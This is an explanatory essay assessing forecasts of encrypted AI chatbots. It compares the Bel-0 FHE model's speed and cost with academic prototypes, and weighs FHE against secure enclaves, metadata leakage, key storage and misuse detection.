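| Kanpak and Unat, October 2026 | GPT-2 small | 1 H100 | All | 544 seconds |
| Belfort, November 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 B200 | All (at most 128 tokens) | 0.6 seconds |

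Kanpak and Unat described a fully encrypted generation loop eight weeks before Belfort's launch, so Bel-0 wasn't the first language model of any size to work this way. Their loop ran GPT-2 small, though, which is tiny by current standards, and it took nine minutes per token, too slow for practical use. Belfort's speed claim is also narrower than it sounds, because Park and colleagues had already reached, but not exceeded, one token per second with part of the prompt unencrypted.

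The announcement also describes Bel-0 as more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes, based on a comparison with Sylph, which produces 0.083 tokens per second. Bel-0 is 1.7 times faster than the speed given in the slides. It uses much more expensive GPUs but leaves nothing in plaintext. Bel-0 is still a real advance, because it seems to be the first model of this size that the public can try with the whole prompt encrypted.

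### A cent per token

Bel-0 produces 1.7 tokens per second on eight B200 GPUs. If each B200 rents for $5 an hour, a token costs about 0.65 cents, and at $10 an hour it costs about 1.3 cents. Hindi's target of one cent per token is met if a B200 rents for less than about $7.65 an hour. Rental prices vary between providers, but at any price from $4 to $15 an hour, the cost per token is within a factor of two of his target.

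Belfort expects to get far more tokens per dollar by letting several users share one B200, and estimates 2,800, or $357 per million tokens. This is a projection from benchmarks, and the users' evaluation keys could take up too much memory. A B200 has 192 gigabytes, which four users' keys would nearly fill if they all had to be loaded at once. People in the same organisation could share a key, which would reduce the memory needed.

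Even at that price, encrypted tokens would cost 2,000 times as much as unencrypted ones, which Faisal puts at 5.6 million per dollar. Faisal also reports Belfort's figure for the gap, "more than 600 times", which doesn't match the two numbers beside it. Perhaps Belfort assumed a more expensive way of running the unencrypted model.

The speed gap is much smaller. For a single user, Bel-0 is about 70 times slower than the same model without encryption. The cost gap is larger because an ordinary server handles many users at once. aistack's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026) tested GLM-5.2, a far larger open model, on a machine with eight B200s and got 170 tokens per second across 16 users. That is 100 times Bel-0's output from the same number of GPUs.

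### Right date, different route

The one-cent cost Hindi forecast has been reached more than a year early, but hardly any of the reduction came from where he expected. Bel-0 runs on GPUs that NVIDIA developed for ordinary AI and uses a scheme that Zama doesn't, without a compressed model or a dedicated FHE chip. Hindi's guess that cryptography would bring at least a fivefold gain was too low, though it was his most cautious estimate after the one for compression. Kanpak and Unat got an almost ninefold gain on a single, unchanged GPU just by reorganising the computation.

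The figure of $5,000 per encrypted token was an estimate for TFHE on an ordinary processor, not a price anyone paid. Some of the apparent progress since 2023 comes from using CKKS, which already existed when Hindi wrote, so FHE hasn't become 500,000 times faster. He was right that the cost would fall enormously, but his calculation is not good evidence that TFHE or FHE accelerators will make encrypted chatbots cheap.

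Bel-0 has already fulfilled the forecast of "end-to-end encrypted AI within 5 years" if it means only that somebody would get it to work. But Hindi had privacy by default in mind, which requires a service that millions can afford. Belfort plans a version for many users in 2027, along with a 27-billion-parameter model designed for encryption. Belfort hopes that dedicated hardware will make encrypted AI cheaper than running a model in-house by 2029, a year after Hindi's deadline.

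## How do cryptographers judge the case?

Cryptographers who write about AI and privacy generally accept that FHE could stop a chatbot's provider from reading prompts, but they doubt that it is worth the cost or would give people as much privacy as Hindi suggests. Most of them judge FHE for AI in general. Jeremy Kun of Google and Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University, for example, both wrote about it without mentioning Hindi or Zama. Menting assessed Hindi's forecast by name, but as a market analyst.

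### The cost of encryption

Google's open-source compiler, HEIR, turns ordinary programs, including trained AI models, into programs that run on encrypted data. In September 2026 Kun (2026) gave timings for four small models, each on a single processor thread:

| Model | Time on encrypted data |
|---|---|
| Credit card fraud detector | 2 seconds |
| Network intrusion detector | 30 seconds |
| Content recommender | 5 minutes |
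| Detector for a spoken "wake word" | 20 minutes |

The fraud detector takes half a millisecond without encryption, so FHE makes it about 4,000 times slower. The detector is also an easy case for FHE, because the private data fits in one CKKS ciphertext and the calculation is short enough to need no bootstrapping. The 2-second figure excludes network delays and the one-time work of generating and uploading the user's keys.

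Kun's colleagues ran the encrypted recommender in about 500 milliseconds on a GPU similar to an H100, 600 times as fast as on the single thread. The unencrypted version takes 10 milliseconds, so the slowdown is about 50-fold. But the unencrypted version ran on one processor thread handling one request at a time, and an ordinary service would handle many requests at once.

The best reply to complaints about speed is *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption* (Kun, 2026), a post on Google's blog. Kun argues that without FHE, a service often has to choose between offering a feature and keeping the data private. With FHE it can do both if it pays for the computation, and the price is falling fast. This is close to Hindi's position, and Kun too wants the technology to become "ubiquitous". Google has interests on both sides, since it works with FHE hardware companies,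 including Belfort, and sells enclaves through its cloud business.

Kun is much less hopeful about language models. In the September article he calls encrypted ones "still very far away from being practical", because they take seconds per token even on eight GPUs and all those he knows of send each token back to the user's device for decryption. By the end of November, neither problem applied to the best systems. Kanpak and Unat had kept the whole token-generation loop on the server, and Bel-0 did the same at 0.6 seconds per token.

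His point about keys has held up better. The largest HEIR examples need about 43 gigabytes of evaluation keys per user, nearly as much as Bel-0. Kun estimates that keys for a million users would fill 512 hard drives of 20 terabytes each and cost about $250,000. Both figures are too low by a factor of about four. The keys would take up 43 petabytes, which would fill about 2,150 drives and cost over $1 million, though that is still only about a dollar per user.

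The harder problem is getting the keys into the GPU. Kun estimates that loading one user's keys takes hundreds of milliseconds, about as long as the computation, and the GPU can't serve anyone else in the meantime. Programs that avoid bootstrapping might need only a gigabyte of keys, so one large GPU could hold the keys of about 50 users. Language models can't avoid bootstrapping, and newer schemes tend to need bigger keys. Until someone cuts the memory tenfold, Kun is looking only for applications without many simultaneous users, but privacy by default would require serving everybody.

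He thinks FHE is already useful for some smaller jobs. Suppose a factory wants the manufacturer of an expensive machine to diagnose its faults. The factory wants to hide the machine's settings and output because they would interest competitors. The manufacturer wants to hide its diagnostic model. The model can be fairly small, there are few factories, and nobody minds waiting for the report. Kun also suggests computing joint statistics for two companies that don't want to share their records, and infrequent face or fingerprint checks, such as on an employee's first day. A law firm with a confidential contract is like the factory in most respects, but it would probably want a much larger model.

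Green doubted that FHE would get even as far as it has. In Cryptography Engineering's *Let’s talk about AI and end-to-end encryption*, from January 2025, he wrote that FHE really only worked for "very tiny" models that a weak phone or laptop could run anyway, and that he expected this to remain so for a long time. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) likewise dismisses homomorphic encryption as too immature for AI at scale. (Anthropic sells access to a chatbot, and Pattern Labs sells AI security services.)

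Bel-0's 8 billion parameters are not tiny, so Green was too pessimistic about size. But he was right that users could often run the same model themselves. At 4 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 4 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Someone who wants private answers from that model doesn't need to pay a cent per token. FHE is more useful for models that users can't run themselves, and Belfort is aiming for models with 27 billion and then 70 billion parameters.

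### Enclaves cost almost nothing

FHE also has to compete with enclaves, which already give people private chatbots at nearly full speed. In *Mind the Trust Gap* (May 2025), Biderman, Narayan and Ré at Stanford tested an enclave that covered both an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100. The user's device and the enclave first agree on a fresh encryption key. The device then asks for an "attestation", which identifies the hardware and the software running on it and is signed with keys built into the chips. If the attestation matches what the device expects, the device sends the encrypted prompt. The enclave decrypts the prompt, runs the model on plaintext and encrypts the answer.

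Since the model works on plaintext, its arithmetic is as fast as usual. The extra time comes mostly from encrypting data whenever it moves between the processor and the GPU, which makes up a larger share of the total for small models because they finish their calculations quickly. With a 32-billion-parameter model and inputs of around 8,000 tokens, the enclave added just under 1% to the response time. At the batch sizes typical of online chat, an 8-billion-parameter model was 4.6% slower and a 3-billion-parameter one 28.5% slower. Checking the attestation also added 2 to 6 seconds at the start of each chat. Encryption makes Bel-0's model, which also has 8 billion parameters, about 70 times slower.

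Companies already sell this kind of privacy. Moxie Marlinspike, who created Signal, runs an enclave-based chatbot called Confer. He says only users can read their chats, according to *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (Constantin, 2026). In October 2026 the browser company Brave added enclaves to its Leo assistant for one model, GLM 5.3 Flash, as Sudhanshu K (2026) reported on the technology site PiunikaWeb. Meta had announced an enclave-based private chat for WhatsApp in May.

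But an enclave replaces trust in the provider with trust in the hardware. Biderman and colleagues had to trust AMD and NVIDIA, and also Microsoft, because their demonstration ran on closed-source software in Microsoft's cloud. They warn that nobody has audited their prototype. In September 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argued that enclaves don't resolve the conflict between AI features and encrypted messaging. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) write in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* that end-to-end encryption offers mathematical guarantees. They are less worried about AI that runs entirely on the user's device.

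Secure enclaves have had serious failures. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes TEE.fail, an attack that defeated the latest protections from all three big chipmakers, including the AMD and NVIDIA technology in the Stanford test. The attacker places a small piece of hardware between a memory chip and its slot and takes over the operating system, which takes three minutes in all. A remote hacker can't do this, but the company that owns the machine can, and Schneier points out that enclaves are supposed to protect against this kind of physical access.

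Software mistakes can be just as damaging. The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's enclave system before launch and found several flaws that broke its privacy protections. Meta fixed them all, but Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that enclaves "aren't a silver bullet". Daniel Kahn Gillmor of the American Civil Liberties Union, who blogs as dkg, called their foundations "shaky", especially when the adversary is as powerful as Meta. His baseline for anyone who wants AI in their messages is to run it on their own device, and he doesn't recommend FHE as the alternative to enclaves.

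TEE.fail would achieve nothing against FHE, because the server has neither the plaintext nor the key. The attack therefore supports Hindi's view that hardware shouldn't be the only protection, but it doesn't show that enclaves are useless. Green calls Apple's version "vastly weaker" than encryption but much better than ordinary AI servers, which employees can presumably log into. Someone who mainly fears a data breach or a curious employee gets most of FHE's benefit from an enclave, at a tiny fraction of the cost. FHE is worth its much higher cost only to someone who fears the operator, or a government that can give the operator orders.

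### What the server can still see

Hindi predicted that people would stop caring about privacy because the design would guarantee it. But even a perfect FHE chatbot would reveal the time, size and network address of each request, as Belfort acknowledges. If a law firm sends hundreds of requests on the night before a merger, the provider can guess that something is happening without reading any of them.

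The length of the answer can leak too. A language model normally produces a special marker when it has finished, but under encryption the server can't read it. The server can keep generating tokens up to a fixed limit, which wastes a lot of computation. Otherwise the user's device has to signal it to stop, which reveals roughly how long the answer was.

An FHE service could fix some of this. It could send requests by Oblivious HTTP, as Brave does for Leo, so that a relay run by another party sees the user's address but can't read the request, and the AI server receives the request without the address. It could also pad every prompt to the same length, though the server would then have to compute on the padding as well.

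The user's software is harder to deal with. It sees the prompt before encryption and holds the secret key, and the company that runs the model will often have written it. One malicious update could send the key to the company. Signal's users face the same risk, which is one reason Signal publishes its code. Hindi's HTTPZ proposal would help by giving the keys to the browser instead of the website, but people would then have to trust whoever makes the browser.

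Since FHE doesn't prove which program the server ran, a provider could promise a large model, run a small one to save money and return a valid encrypted answer. Enclaves offer some evidence of which program ran, because attestation identifies the software. A provider could in principle run FHE inside an enclave. If somebody then broke the enclave, the user would lose that evidence, but her data would stay encrypted.

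FHE's mathematical guarantee also depends on an extra assumption called circular security, which holds that a scheme stays secure even when it encrypts its own key. Kun notes that FHE needs this assumption because evaluation keys contain the user's secret key, or something derived from it, in encrypted form. The assumption doesn't follow from the difficulty of learning with errors, the problem that protects ordinary ciphertexts. Cryptographers widely accept circular security and know of no practical attack that exploits it in the standard schemes, but they haven't proved it.

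### When the provider needs to know

A server that can't read its results can't act on them. Kun says that many people who ask about FHE eventually realise they want the server to learn one bit of information. If a customer logs in with an encrypted fingerprint, the server can compute whether it matches, but the answer is encrypted too. The server could send the answer to the customer's device for decryption, but a thief's device would report "yes" whatever the result.

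Cryptographers can address this with a zero-knowledge proof, which would let the device prove that it decrypted the result honestly without revealing its key. Kun has heard that this is possible but still hard to scale to schemes like CKKS, and it would add more delay. Hindi's example of a firm that compares an encrypted face with an encrypted passport has the same problem, because the firm presumably needs to know whether the face and passport match.

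It matters for chatbots because providers look for people who use them to commit fraud or plan attacks. According to Constantin, Marlinspike says companies now score everything users do for "badness" and send the worst cases to human reviewers. He calls this "a machinery of mass surveillance" and would rather monitor the models, using narrow AI systems that each detect one kind of bad behaviour. He has a commercial interest in this view, since Confer can't read its users' chats. Testing a model can show that it will help with fraud, but can't identify who is asking for that help.

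The legal scholar Barczentewicz observes in *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* that enclaves already make human review harder. But a provider can program an enclave to run a misuse detector on the plaintext and release only a warning, whereas with FHE only the user can decrypt the warning.

A provider could still block bad requests without learning about them. Suppose an encrypted detector produces v, which is 1 for an acceptable prompt and 0 for a dangerous one. The server can then compute

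v × answer + (1 − v) × refusal

and return the result. If v is 1, the user decrypts the answer, and if it is 0 she decrypts the refusal. The server never finds out which. Running the detector on encrypted data would add to the cost, although the model can also refuse by itself if its developers trained it to, since encryption doesn't change its behaviour.

The provider loses the ability to notice patterns across requests. It couldn't ban someone who had asked for help with a weapon a thousand times in different words, or study the wording that finally worked. This makes little difference for an 8-billion-parameter model that anyone can download. It would matter much more for the strongest models, which users can't run at home and so have the most reason to want encrypted.

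### Whose assistant is it?

In January 2025, Green worried mainly about who controls an AI assistant. An assistant that answers messages, books dinner and negotiates with lenders needs access to nearly everything on a person's phone. Meanwhile, the EU and the UK had been debating laws to make companies scan private messages for child abuse images, grooming and, in the UK's case, hate speech and fraud. Most of this scanning requires AI that understands conversations. According to Green, these plans had stalled partly because such systems are very hard to build without exposing private data.

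A general-purpose assistant would remove that obstacle. Once it was on everyone's phone, the police could ask it whether its owner had illegal images or seemed to be cheating on their taxes. Governments could describe this as protecting privacy, since no officer would look through anyone's files and the police would hear only about probable offenders. Green argues that the important choice is then who is allowed to question the assistant, not whether it runs on the phone or in an enclave, and he isn't confident that society will choose correctly.

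He doesn't apply this argument to FHE, but most of it carries over. An FHE provider has an advantage over one that stores readable chats, because it would have only ciphertext to hand over if it received a government order. But the government could instead order the company that makes the phone or the app to run an extra query and report the decrypted result. Encrypted computation could even make scanning easier to introduce. A server could check messages against a secret detection model without reading the messages or revealing the model, and the user's app would only have to pass on the answer.
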